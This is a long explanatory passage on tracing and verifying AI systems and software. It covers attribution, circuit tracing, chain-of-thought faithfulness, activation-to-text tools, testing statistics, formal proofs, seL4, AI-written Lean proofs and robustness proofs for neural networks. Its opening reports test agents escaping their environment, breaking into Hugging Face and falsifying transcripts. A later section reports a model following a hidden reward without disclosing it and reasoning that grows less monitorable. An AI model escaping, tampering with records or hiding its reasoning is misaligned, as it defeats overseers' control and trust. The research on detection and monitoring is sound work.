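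Sometimes investigators have only a record. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026) reports in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research had about 1,300 transcripts but could not query the main model involved, so they could not change one detail and see whether the model still did the same thing. The transcripts were not fully reliable either. METR found that the agents had looked for ways to falsify them and had succeeded in small ways in about 7% of those it evaluated.

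Replay is useful mainly because it allows such experiments. If the software adds numbers in a fixed order, as in the test where a Qwen model gave 1,000 identical answers, an investigator can change one word of the prompt and know that the change caused any difference in the output, though not how it did so.

### Dividing a score among the inputs

Feature attribution scores each part of a particular input by its contribution to the model's output. A popular version uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. The procedure adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each feature changes the output when it is added.

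Suppose a lender gives points for a steady income (A) and a guarantor (B). Here are two formulas it might use:

| Features present | Points under f | Points under g |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 10 | 20 |
| B only | 0 | 10 |
| A and B | 30 | 30 |

An applicant with both features gets 30 points under either formula. With two features, the Shapley value of A is

½ × [f(A) − f(neither)] + ½ × [f(A and B) − f(B)]

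Under f, the income adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 20. The guarantor adds nothing if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its value is 10. Under g, the income always adds 20 and the guarantor always adds 10, so the attributions are the same for both formulas.

But under g the two features count separately, while under f a guarantor adds no points without an income. An applicant who loses her guarantor drops 20 points under f and only 10 under g. The Shapley values divide up the 30 points consistently, but they do not identify the mechanism, and they would mislead anyone who took the guarantor's value as the number of points lost without the guarantor. The lender can find that number by running the formula again without the guarantor.

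Twenty features have more than a million combinations, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample of them. Most models also cannot run with a feature missing. The program has to fill the gap, perhaps with the incomes of other applicants, and the choice of substitute affects the result.

Attribution methods for images often produce a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that seem to matter most. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reviews evidence that such maps can still look plausible after researchers have replaced a network's weights with random numbers. Researchers have also altered images so that the map changed while the network's output stayed the same. A map that highlights a mole's ragged edge may therefore look like a dermatologist's reasoning even if the network did not rely on the edge.

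### Following the steps inside a language model

Circuit tracing is a method of looking for the steps between a model's input and its output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a version developed at Anthropic, which starts from one prompt and the token that the model produced next. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram whose points mostly stand for concepts inside the model and whose arrows show how strongly one point affects another.

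Because some neurons have several unrelated functions, the researchers first train a substitute for the model's neurons. The substitute has far more units, called features, but only about a hundred are active at any one token. They label a feature by reading passages of text that activate it. In a test on a small model, the substitute produced the same next token as the original for only half of the prompts. The researchers therefore add correction terms for each prompt they study, so that the two outputs match exactly. Nobody can interpret these corrections, but they show how much the features leave unexplained.

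Each arrow's value is the activity of one feature multiplied by the strength of its connection to another. If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a strength of 0.5, the arrow between them has a value of 2. The values of all the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. To make this addition possible, the researchers hold fixed the model's attention, which moves information from one token to another. The graph therefore shows what information moved but not why the model moved it, which is the main question for some prompts.

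A full graph can have millions of arrows, so a program removes the points that matter least to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the points and reduces the behaviour explained by only 20%. The smaller graph may still have hundreds of points and tens of thousands of arrows, so researchers simplify it by grouping related features by hand.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of the prompts is "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The model might have memorised the answer, or it might have got from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The paper's attribution graph for this prompt contained both a direct route from Dallas to Austin and the two-step route through Texas.

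A graph that reproduces the right output could still describe the wrong mechanism, just as f and g produce the same attributions. So the researchers intervened in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became less active and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model produced words that were not capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, because a purely memorised answer would not have changed in this way.

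Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from their attribution graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. They think even these examples reveal only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. It can also be hard to tell why a feature is missing from a graph. In about half of the poems they studied, they found features for a rhyming word that the model had not yet written. In the others, the model may not have planned a rhyme, or the substitute model used to build the graph may have lacked the right features. Each graph also explains only one token, but an agent may produce thousands of tokens before it submits a form on a website.

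### Reasoning that the model writes down

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is easy to read, and it helps cause the answer because each token becomes input for the next. But it may leave out something that influenced the answer.

Researchers measure how often a model's written reasoning omits an influence on its answer by asking questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user favours option C. If the model switches to C only when the hint is present, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. If the model switches on 100 questions and its reasoning mentions the hint on 70 of them, the reasoning is faithful in 70% of cases by this measure.

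The latest evidence is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting the reasoning into words. OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. With these newer models, more of the computation may be hidden from someone who reads the text, though the findings do not show how often the written reasoning leaves something out.

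In an experiment published in May 2026, Anthropic researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and it always gave one. When they added a line of code to its instructions implying that even numbers would earn a reward, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The comparison shows that the added line caused the change, although this was one artificial prompt and the effect was sensitive to its wording.

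*Lie to Me* (March 2026) tested reasoning models from several developers with planted hints. Overall faithfulness was 69.7% when a Claude Sonnet model judged the texts and 82.6% when another automatic method did, so the share of omissions was about 30% or 17%. The two methods differed by 43 percentage points on hints that appealed to a user's opinion. The reasoning also acknowledged hints more often than the final answers did, so an organisation that stores only the answers may lose the best evidence of what influenced them.

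In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found lower rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. The higher rates in 2026 don't prove that models have become more faithful, because the studies used different hints, models and judges.

All these tests measure whether a model mentions an influence researchers already know about. A model could mention every planted hint and still leave out what drives its ordinary answers. Written reasoning is therefore more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out.

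### Translating internal activity into text

Another approach is to put the model's internal numbers into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a pair of language models that do this. One takes the list of numbers that represents the target model's state at a single token and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other tries to rebuild the original numbers from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards both for accurate rebuilding. The researchers score the result by

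1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt numbers ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean)

The trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8, on a scale where 1 means perfect rebuilding and 0 means no improvement on the guess.

The pair could have developed a private code that looked like English. To test this, the researchers reworded the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Scores fell only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

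This method helped trace an odd behaviour to its source. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the user's message mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected faulty training examples and later found some in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had been left in the original language. The descriptions had only suggested where to look, and the training data provided independent evidence.

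Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the descriptions contain false claims about the input text "at a substantial rate", which training did not reduce. A description of a passage on Korean historical records might include a king whom the passage never mentions. Claims are more reliable when they concern the general theme rather than details, or when they recur at several neighbouring tokens. When the researchers edited a description to replace a planned rhyme on "rabbit" with one on "mouse" and fed the change back into the model, the rhyme changed only about half the time.

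Claims about what the model represents internally are much harder to verify than claims about the input text, which a reader can check against the text. The describing model may also be guessing. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examined earlier methods of this kind and found signs that they drew on the describing model's own knowledge. The same research showed that someone with only the conversation transcript could solve the existing tests, as *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes. A better test uses a secret that researchers trained into the target model and that does not appear in the transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closer to this kind of test when they had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the descriptions found the root cause more often than agents without them.

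Activation oracles, a related kind of model, answer specific questions about another model's internal activity. In an informal check reported in *Activation Oracles* (2025), a small Qwen model described the film *Her* and got three of 14 details wrong. The oracle flagged three statements as doubtful, two of them correctly, but asking the Qwen model follow-up questions worked about as well. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that an oracle's stated confidence can be a poor guide to whether its answer is right. Oracles can also have blind spots for particular concepts after further training, according to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026). An oracle's failure to mention deception, for instance, is weak evidence that the model's activity contains no sign of it.

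### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scans with standard methods. Some spots in its brain appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The neuroscientists had tested thousands of spots without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 1,000 tests will produce about 50 false alarms.

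*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports something similar for neural networks. The researchers fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a copy of the language model BERT that had random weights and so had learned nothing. They looked for internal activity that matched whether each review was positive or negative, and many patterns appeared to match. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity, also predicted the reviews' sentiment better than chance.

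Correcting for the number of tests removes the matching patterns. The probe succeeds because a random network scrambles its input without destroying all the information in it, so the probe can still pick up traces of words like "awful". Its success shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. Other research has found apparently meaningful features, and even causal explanations, in random networks.

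The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate that could be wrong. Researchers should run the same method on randomised copies of the network and check whether the trained one gives a clearly better result. If the trained network were no better than 20 random copies, it would beat them all by chance only one time in 21, or just under 5%. Researchers should also report how much the explanation changes with different data or settings.

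Even an explanation that passes these checks may not be the only one that fits the evidence. If we know only that income gets 20 points and the guarantor 10, then f and g fit the lender's formula equally well. More precise measurement cannot separate them, but asking what happens without the guarantor does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls a task identifiable when the evidence singles out one explanation, and argues that the most common tasks in the field are not identifiable. When a task is not identifiable, researchers should report all the explanations that remain.

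Tracing a decision is harder in networks because they often have several routes to the same output. If researchers switch off one route, another may take over, and the researchers may wrongly conclude that the first did nothing. The Dallas experiment is more convincing than a switching-off test because it replaced Texas with another state inside the network and produced a specific new answer. But the researchers had also found a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the step through Texas is only part of the explanation.

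### Using a model that people can read

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations should stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions and use models that people can read instead. If an explanation agrees with a black box 90% of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten, and nobody can tell in advance which cases. If it always agrees, the black box is unnecessary because the explanation can replace it.

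One of Rudin's examples is a set of rules that predicts whether a person will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Florida, the rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a secret commercial score that US courts have used. The rules are both the cause of the prediction and the reason for it. A defendant can check whether they used the right age and number of offences, and can also object to a rule that counts being male against him.

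Rudin restated the argument in an August 2026 interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (Scallan, 2026). While working on New York's power grid, Rudin first tried a black box, which recommended repairs that made no sense. Engineers could read the simpler models and point out mistakes in them and in the data, and those models became more accurate than the black boxes. Rudin and colleagues have since proved, under broad conditions, that simple models can match complex ones when the data are noisy. If two borrowers have identical records and only one repays, no model can predict both correctly from those records, and a more complicated model may only fit noise in the data.

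Many datasets also allow a large number of different models with about the same accuracy, which Rudin calls a Rashomon set. A large set is likely to include some simple models. It also makes explanations less definite, because one good model may reject a loan applicant because of her income and another because of how long she has been employed. Each explanation may be faithful to its model, but the applicant can fairly ask why the lender chose that model. Rudin recommends checking which features matter in every good model and which matter only in some.

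The usual reply to Rudin's argument is that it covers loans, crime and many medical records but not language or images. Each column in a table of loan data has a meaning, but a single pixel has almost none. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that justify an answer by showing similar parts of training photographs, but a neural network still computes the similarity. No model simple enough for a person to read can write like a modern chatbot. Rudin's argument is therefore a good reason to require readable models where they work about as well as opaque ones, but anyone investigating a chatbot or an AI agent still has to study a black box.

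### Anthropic's change of priorities

Researchers who study such systems have become less ambitious about explaining them completely. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that a Google DeepMind team had shifted from fully reverse-engineering networks to solving practical safety problems. Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long aimed to break networks into understandable parts and describe how the parts produce behaviour, reported a similar change on December 3, 2026. According to Lindsey, a complete account has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months.

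One reason to trace a model's decision back to its causes is the concern that written reasoning will reveal less as models improve. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. They often don't need a complete account. For example, to decide whether a model treated a real website as part of a test, they need evidence about that one question and an experiment to check it.

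Translating internal activity into text has proved more practical, and Anthropic now bases some of its monitors for deployed models on such tools. Lindsey's team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

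## Checking a program that people wrote

People who write a program usually know what they want it to do, so they can check whether it does. They can run it on examples and inspect the results, or try to prove that it meets its specification. Tests cover only some of the possible runs, while a proof can cover all of them, but only for the properties stated in the specification.

### Counting paths

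A program branches wherever a condition determines what it does next. Each two-way branch can double the number of paths through the code. Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, consider a program of 1,000 lines with one such branch every ten lines, which they regard as typical. It has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, paths. Testing one path a second would take some 10¹³ times the lifetime of the universe, taken as 10 billion years.

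Automation does not help enough. In *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, Symons and Horner (2019) imagine an automated tester limited only by the time light takes to travel one metre. It would still need about 10,000 lifetimes to finish.

The number of paths is only a rough guide to how hard a program is to test. It can overstate the difficulty because some paths are impossible. For example, no run can follow both a branch that requires a temperature below 0 and a later branch that requires the same temperature reading to be above 30. The number can also understate the difficulty because a path that works for one input may fail for another, as when a line divides by x and x is 0.

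Engineers often settle for tests that take every branch both ways at least once, which may require very few tests. Suppose a billing program sets the number of items to zero if an order is cancelled, and divides the bill by the number of items if the customer wants an average price. Two tests are enough to take both branches both ways: a cancelled order without an average price, and a normal order with an average price. Both tests pass. But a cancelled order with an average price makes the program divide by zero.

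### What random tests can establish

Symons and Horner also argue that ordinary statistics cannot make up for the untested paths, because statistical methods assume that errors follow some probability distribution and nothing guarantees this for software. In *Software Error as a Limit to Inquiry for Finite Agents*, they imagine taking a well-behaved program and adding a piece of code whose errors follow no such distribution. A finite sample might miss that piece, so a tester could never know whether the statistics applied.

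The reply is that the probabilities can come from the choice of inputs. A given program either fails on an input or does not. If testers draw inputs at random from actual use, each test has a definite probability p of failing, however tangled the code is. The chance of n independent tests without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the failure rate p is 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 tests without a failure is about 5%. So 3,000 tests without a failure put the failure rate below about 0.1% at 95% confidence. The confidence level already allows for the possibility that the tests missed the faulty code by bad luck. The testers don't need to know how the program works inside, so the same bound can apply to a neural network.

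Symons and Horner object that even long use exercises only a tiny share of the paths through a program, and that observed failures don't show how faults are spread through the code. Both points are true, but the bound is on how often the program fails in use, which people can estimate without knowing where the faults are.

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a nuclear reactor whose owner offered to test its emergency shutdown software in this way. The design allowed one failure in 1,000 demands, a modest target because the reactor also had a simple backup system that used no software. Showing this with 99% confidence required the software to handle 4,603 simulated demands without a failure.

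If the program fails the test, engineers must fix the fault and test again. Repeating the same test is too lenient, because even a bad program would eventually pass by luck. Littlewood and Wright calculate that a failure on the 1,000th demand should lengthen the next test to 5,635 demands. A failure at the end of the original test should shorten the next one to 2,033, because the long run of successes is still evidence that the program is reliable. They ignore the possibility that the repair introduces a new fault.

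The bound depends on the tests resembling real use. Suppose a program fails on a tenth of all requests of a certain kind and handles all others correctly. If those requests make up one in 1,000 of the tests, the failure rate in testing is 0.01%, but if they make up one in ten requests in actual use, the failure rate there is 1%. Bishop and Povyakalo, in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, offer a way to correct the bound for such differences, but it requires knowing how often each kind of request occurs in actual use. An attacker can change that mix by finding a request that fails and sending only that one.

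Someone must also recognise a failure. For years, the British Post Office blamed branch managers for shortfalls that its Horizon accounting software had produced. Climate scientists usually have no correct answer to compare a simulation's output with.

Very low failure rates take too long to confirm by testing. To show at 95% confidence that a system fails at most once in a given number of hours, engineers have to run it without failure for about three times that long. For a target of one failure in 10 million hours, they would have to run one copy for about 3,400 years.

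### Why the halting problem does not rule out proof

A proof can cover every input at once. Suppose a program adds up the first n odd numbers, starting with 1, then 1 + 3, then 1 + 3 + 5. The totals are 1, 4 and 9, which suggests that the total after k rounds is always k². If it is k² after k rounds, the next round adds 2k + 1 and gives

k² + 2k + 1 = (k + 1)²

The pattern therefore continues forever, so the program returns n² for every n. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, notes that Alan Turing and John von Neumann each proved a small program correct with this kind of method in the 1940s.

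Turing's 1936 result on the halting problem is that no procedure can correctly tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. A short proof starts by supposing that such a procedure exists. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses the procedure to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text. If the answer is yes, D runs forever, and if it is no, D stops. When D receives its own text, the procedure's answer is wrong either way, so the procedure cannot exist.

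Rice's theorem extends this result to any property of a program's input and output that some programs have and others lack. Suppose a perfect checker could tell whether a program returns n² for every n. To find out whether a program P stops, a programmer could write a program that runs P and then returns n². This second program would pass the check exactly when P stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem.

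Both theorems rule out a single method that gives the right answer for every program, but people can still prove that a particular program is correct, as the odd-number example shows. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato define a verifier as a procedure that answers "true" or "don't know". It is sound if the answer "true" is never wrong. For any property covered by Rice's theorem, a sound verifier must answer "don't know" about some programs that have the property. A programmer who gets this answer can supply a missing step of the proof or rewrite the program to make the property easier to prove.

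### Model checking

For systems with a finite number of states, a computer can find the proof by searching them. Two traffic lights at a crossing, each red, amber or green, have nine possible states between them. A program called a model checker starts with both lights red, works out every state that can follow, and continues until it finds no new ones. If none of the states it finds has both lights green, that proves the lights are never green together. If one does, the sequence of states leading to it shows the engineers how it can happen.

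Each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of states, so listing them soon becomes impossible. Many model checkers instead use formulas that each describe a huge set of states. According to Symons and Horner, engineers have verified hardware circuits with at least 10⁵⁰ states, far more than the 10³⁰ paths that nobody could test. A model checker also found errors in a control system for protecting buildings from earthquakes, including some that would have made the buildings less resistant.

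Despite these successes, Symons and Horner conclude that all the approaches they survey are practical only for programs with fewer than about ten two-way branches. This seems to conflict with their own examples. A more serious limit is that engineers often check a simplified model of the program, which may differ from the real code.

### An argument from non-standard numbers

Symons and Horner also try to prove that no method could fully verify software that does arithmetic, even if the halting problem had a solution. Logicians wrote the axioms of arithmetic to describe 0, 1, 2 and so on, but any collection of objects that satisfies the axioms is a model of them. Some models, called non-standard, differ in structure from the ordinary numbers, for example by including extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary one. The Löwenheim-Skolem theorem implies that there are infinitely many models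 with different structures.

By Symons and Horner's definition, a program meets its specification only if every model of the specification corresponds to some model of the program. They assume that each model needs its own check and that each check takes at least some minimum time, so checking a specification with infinitely many models would take infinite time.

A reviewer objected that people who specify arithmetic normally mean the ordinary numbers, and that checking one model would be enough because the same sentences are true in all the models. Symons and Horner reply that nothing prevents a specification from including non-standard models, and that models can agree on every sentence and still differ in structure.

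The reviewer's claim about sentences is wrong for Robinson arithmetic, the weak set of axioms used in the argument, because some of its models contain a number that equals itself plus one and others do not. But the reviewer is right about what people normally mean. Symons and Horner try to answer this point by constructing infinitely many models that contain only the ordinary numbers. They take a sentence that can be neither proved nor disproved from the axioms, and add either that sentence or its negation to the axioms. One of the two must be false of the ordinary numbers, so any model in which that one is true is non-standard.

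A simpler flaw in the argument is that it assumes each model needs its own check. Anything that follows from the axioms is true in all their models, so one proof can cover infinitely many cases, just as one line of algebra covered every n in the odd-number program.

### What the seL4 proof covers

The microkernel seL4 is one of the best-known verified programs. A microkernel is the innermost part of an operating system and controls which memory and devices other programs can use. According to the seL4 project, the proof shows that the kernel's C code does exactly what its specification describes. For some versions, the proof extends to the machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Other proofs show that, in a correctly configured system, one program cannot read or change another's data without permission.

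seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the parts that could still go wrong:

- about 340 lines of assembly code in the version for ARM processors
- about 1,200 lines that start up the kernel
- the hardware, which might be faulty or suffer a random change in memory from a cosmic ray
- devices that write directly to memory and might overwrite the kernel
- secrets that leak through the time an operation takes

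The project reports that in more than 15 years nobody has found a functional error in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code. In that time, people found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including the start-up code. The comparison is fairly convincing because both sets of code come from the same project, although start-up and hardware code may also be harder to get right.

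The developers still run hundreds of tests on every change. The project warns that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean", so some of the tests run the verified code to check whether the specification describes what the developers intended.

### Why a proof is not a guarantee

Critics had doubted that anyone could verify a useful program. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which they explain its proof to colleagues, simplify it, generalise it and use it elsewhere. Even then they make mistakes. One published proof of the four-colour theorem stood for 11 years before anyone found the flaw. A program's verification may run to thousands of tedious lines that nobody will read, so De Millo and colleagues thought that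 people could not come to believe it in this way.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis predicted that an automatic verifier would never print "VERIFIED" for a real program, but seL4 shows they were wrong. They also underestimated what proof-checking software can do. A small checker can confirm every step of a proof that no person could survey, so people need to trust the checker and read the theorem, but they don't need to read the whole proof.

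De Millo and colleagues' point about specifications has held up better. Because people's needs are informal, no formal proof can show that a formal specification captures them. Specifications can also be enormous. The French railways' payroll, for example, involved more than 3,000 pay rates. De Millo and colleagues added that programmers often revise a program and its specification in light of each other, so both may contain the same mistake. Someone who sees "VERIFIED" therefore does not know whether the program is safe, or what it will do outside the conditions it was designed for.

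In *Program verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) argued that people can prove things about an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but not about a program, which is a causal model of that structure. In the odd-number example, the algebra works for whole numbers of any size. But if a computer stores the total in 32 bits, the largest number it can hold is 4,294,967,295. When n is 65,536, the total should be one more than that, but on most machines it wraps around to 0, even though the proof is still valid.

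A better proof could describe 32-bit arithmetic and catch this error. Fetzer's point would still apply to the physical chip, because no proof can show that electricity will behave as the description assumes. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter in reply, complained that Fetzer had misrepresented the field, which had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. The two positions are compatible. The seL4 developers accept that they cannot prove anything absolute about the physical world, but their assumptions are much easier to examine than the whole kernel.

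### Proof-checked code written by AI

Proving software correct used to take too much work for most programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described how Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, finding bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). No person will read them, so their value depends on the checker and on which properties people chose to prove.

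In a smaller case, ten AI agents wrote a version of the compression library zlib in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs. They proved that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. This theorem would also hold for a "compressor" that left the data unchanged, so it doesn't rule out every fault, and the library needs its other proofs too.

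kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library with more than 105 million runs on automatically varied inputs. The runs exposed no memory errors in the verified code. They did expose a crash in the part that reads archive files, which nobody had verified, and a memory error in the software that runs every Lean program.

Writing the specification is now often the hard part. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to repair 500 real faults in Python software. About a quarter of the repairs that passed every test were still wrong for some input. A correct formal specification raised the model's success rate from 85% to 95%. When the model had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one, and only 56% of its specifications passed an audit.

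Most of the rejected specifications covered only part of the required behaviour. One task was to draw a frame around all the points in a chart. A specification that only requires every point to lie inside the frame would accept a frame a kilometre wide. A correct one also requires each side of the frame to touch a point.

People also make such mistakes. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 43 projects that required both code and proofs. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87% of the individual requirements but completed only 27 projects. The agents could also try to prove that a requirement was impossible to meet, and these proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. Such proofs cannot expose a requirement that is possible to meet but isn't what anyone wanted.

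Sometimes an existing program serves as the specification. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) describes agents that write a faster version of a program and prove that it is equivalent to the old one. Nobody has to put the requirements into formal language, but the new version keeps any mistakes in the old one.

Proof checkers can have faults too. In September, the security company Trail of Bits published *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). Lean's logic and its compiled code gave different results for one operation on text, and the company used this contradiction to "prove" the theorem in a few lines. The proof had to rely on the compiler to exploit the fault, and that reliance appeared in Lean's list of the proof's assumptions. Lean's developers have fixed the fault.

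Researchers had also found errors in Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) reports that Claude, under close human supervision, has since written a new kernel and proved it consistent. The compiler could still introduce an error, so the developers made another version in a different programming language. The two versions are unlikely to share a compiler fault.

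Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises readers to run some tests before relying on Lean code written by AI. Of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45% came with Lean code, and in many cases nobody had yet run those tests systematically.

### Convergence tests for simulations

For a simulation, modellers also check how quickly the error shrinks as the steps get shorter, and they usually know how quickly it should. For small steps,

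error ≈ C × hᵖ

where h is the length of a step, C is a constant and p is the order of the method. Halving the step divides the error by two if the method is first order and by four if it is second order.

Suppose modellers test a second-order method on a case with a known exact solution. If halving the step twice cuts the error from 0.16 to 0.04 to 0.01, the program is behaving as designed. If the errors are 0.16, 0.08 and 0.04, it is behaving like a first-order method. There is then a fault, usually in the code, that the modellers would miss if they checked only whether the error was shrinking.

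The program for cooling coffee is first order, which is why half-minute steps roughly halved its error. A second-order version first estimates the temperature halfway through the step, then uses the rate of cooling there. Halving the step cuts its error after ten minutes to about a quarter, from 0.040 degrees with one-minute steps to 0.0096 degrees with half-minute steps. But if a programmer mistypes one variable, so that the program uses the temperature at the start of the step instead, halving the step will only halve the error.

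Without an exact solution, modellers can compare three runs with each other. Errors of 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01 mean that successive outputs differ by 0.12 and then 0.03, a ratio of four. Errors of 0.16, 0.08 and 0.04 give differences of 0.08 and 0.04, a ratio of two. But if someone has typed the cooling constant k as 0.01 instead of 0.1, the outputs will still converge at the expected rate, but to the wrong temperature.

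Modellers can catch this mistake by inventing an exact solution. They might decide that the coffee's temperature T should be R + t², where R is the room's temperature and t the time. They then add a term to the cooling equation to make this true:

dT/dt = −k(T − R) + 2t + kt²

Real coffee doesn't behave like this, but the modellers now know the right answer at every moment. If the program has the wrong k in its cooling rule, its output will not approach R + t², however short the steps are.

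A convergence test can expose a mistake in a program that performs billions of operations, without anyone having to follow each one. But it checks only the code that the test case uses, so a climate model tested with its clouds switched off may still have mistakes in its cloud formulas. In sensitive models, runs with different step lengths soon drift apart, so modellers have to compare short runs or long-term averages instead.

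## Checking a system that was trained

The odd-number program has a one-line specification, n², but no known formula specifies which grids of brightness values from a car's camera show a pedestrian. Engineers therefore lack the specification they would need to prove that a pedestrian-detecting network is correct. They can still prove narrower properties, test the network on examples, or do both.

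### What people specify instead

The usual substitute is robustness, which means that a small change to the input should make little difference to the output. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, define it for a network f around one particular input x₀:

for every x, if ‖x₀ − x‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x₀) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

The double bars denote the distance between two inputs or two outputs, and ε and δ are small numbers. For a network that labels images, people usually require only that the label stay the same.

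A proof of robustness covers far more cases than any test. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each can stay the same or go up or down by one brightness level, there are 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, versions of the photograph.

But proving this property doesn't show that the network can recognise pedestrians. If the network labels a photograph of a pedestrian "lamp post", a proof may show only that it labels every slightly altered version "lamp post" too. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* that a network that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust but useless. The proof also wouldn't cover a photograph of the same person in a different coat, because the image would differ by far more than the permitted changes.

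Robustness around one photograph is a local property. Global properties don't depend on a chosen example, so they give stronger guarantees, but they are hard to state when single inputs, such as pixels, mean nothing by themselves. They are easier to state for ACAS Xu, a system for preventing collisions between aircraft. Its networks take five measurements, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, and output either "clear of conflict" or one of four kinds of turn. The system's designers required, for instance, that a network never output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. A pilot can read this rule and agree with it, but a network that satisfies it could still recommend a turn in the wrong direction.

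Ideally, a specification would cover exactly the inputs a network will receive in use. Cordeiro and colleagues note that in most cases nobody can define this set precisely. People approximate it with small regions around the training examples, so the proofs mostly concern inputs very similar to those the network was trained on.

### A proof with two units

A very small network shows how such proofs work. Its input x is any number between −1 and 1, and it has two units. One computes max(x, 0), which is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The other computes max(−x, 0). The output is the sum of the two, and the task is to prove that it is always below 1.5.

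The method that takes the least computation is to bound each unit separately. Each produces a number between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, and it doesn't disprove it either, because there may be no input that gives 2. The method doesn't account for both units receiving the same x. The first unit reaches 1 only when x is 1, and the second is then 0.

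Splitting the problem at x = 0 solves it:

- If x is between 0 and 1, the units give x and 0, so the output is x, which is between 0 and 1.
- If x is between −1 and 0, the units give 0 and −x, so the output is −x, which is also between 0 and 1.

These cases cover every possible input, so the output never exceeds 1.

Another method avoids splitting by bounding each unit with a straight line. For x between −1 and 1, max(x, 0) is never above (x + 1)/2, and max(−x, 0) is never above (1 − x)/2. When we add the lines, x cancels out:

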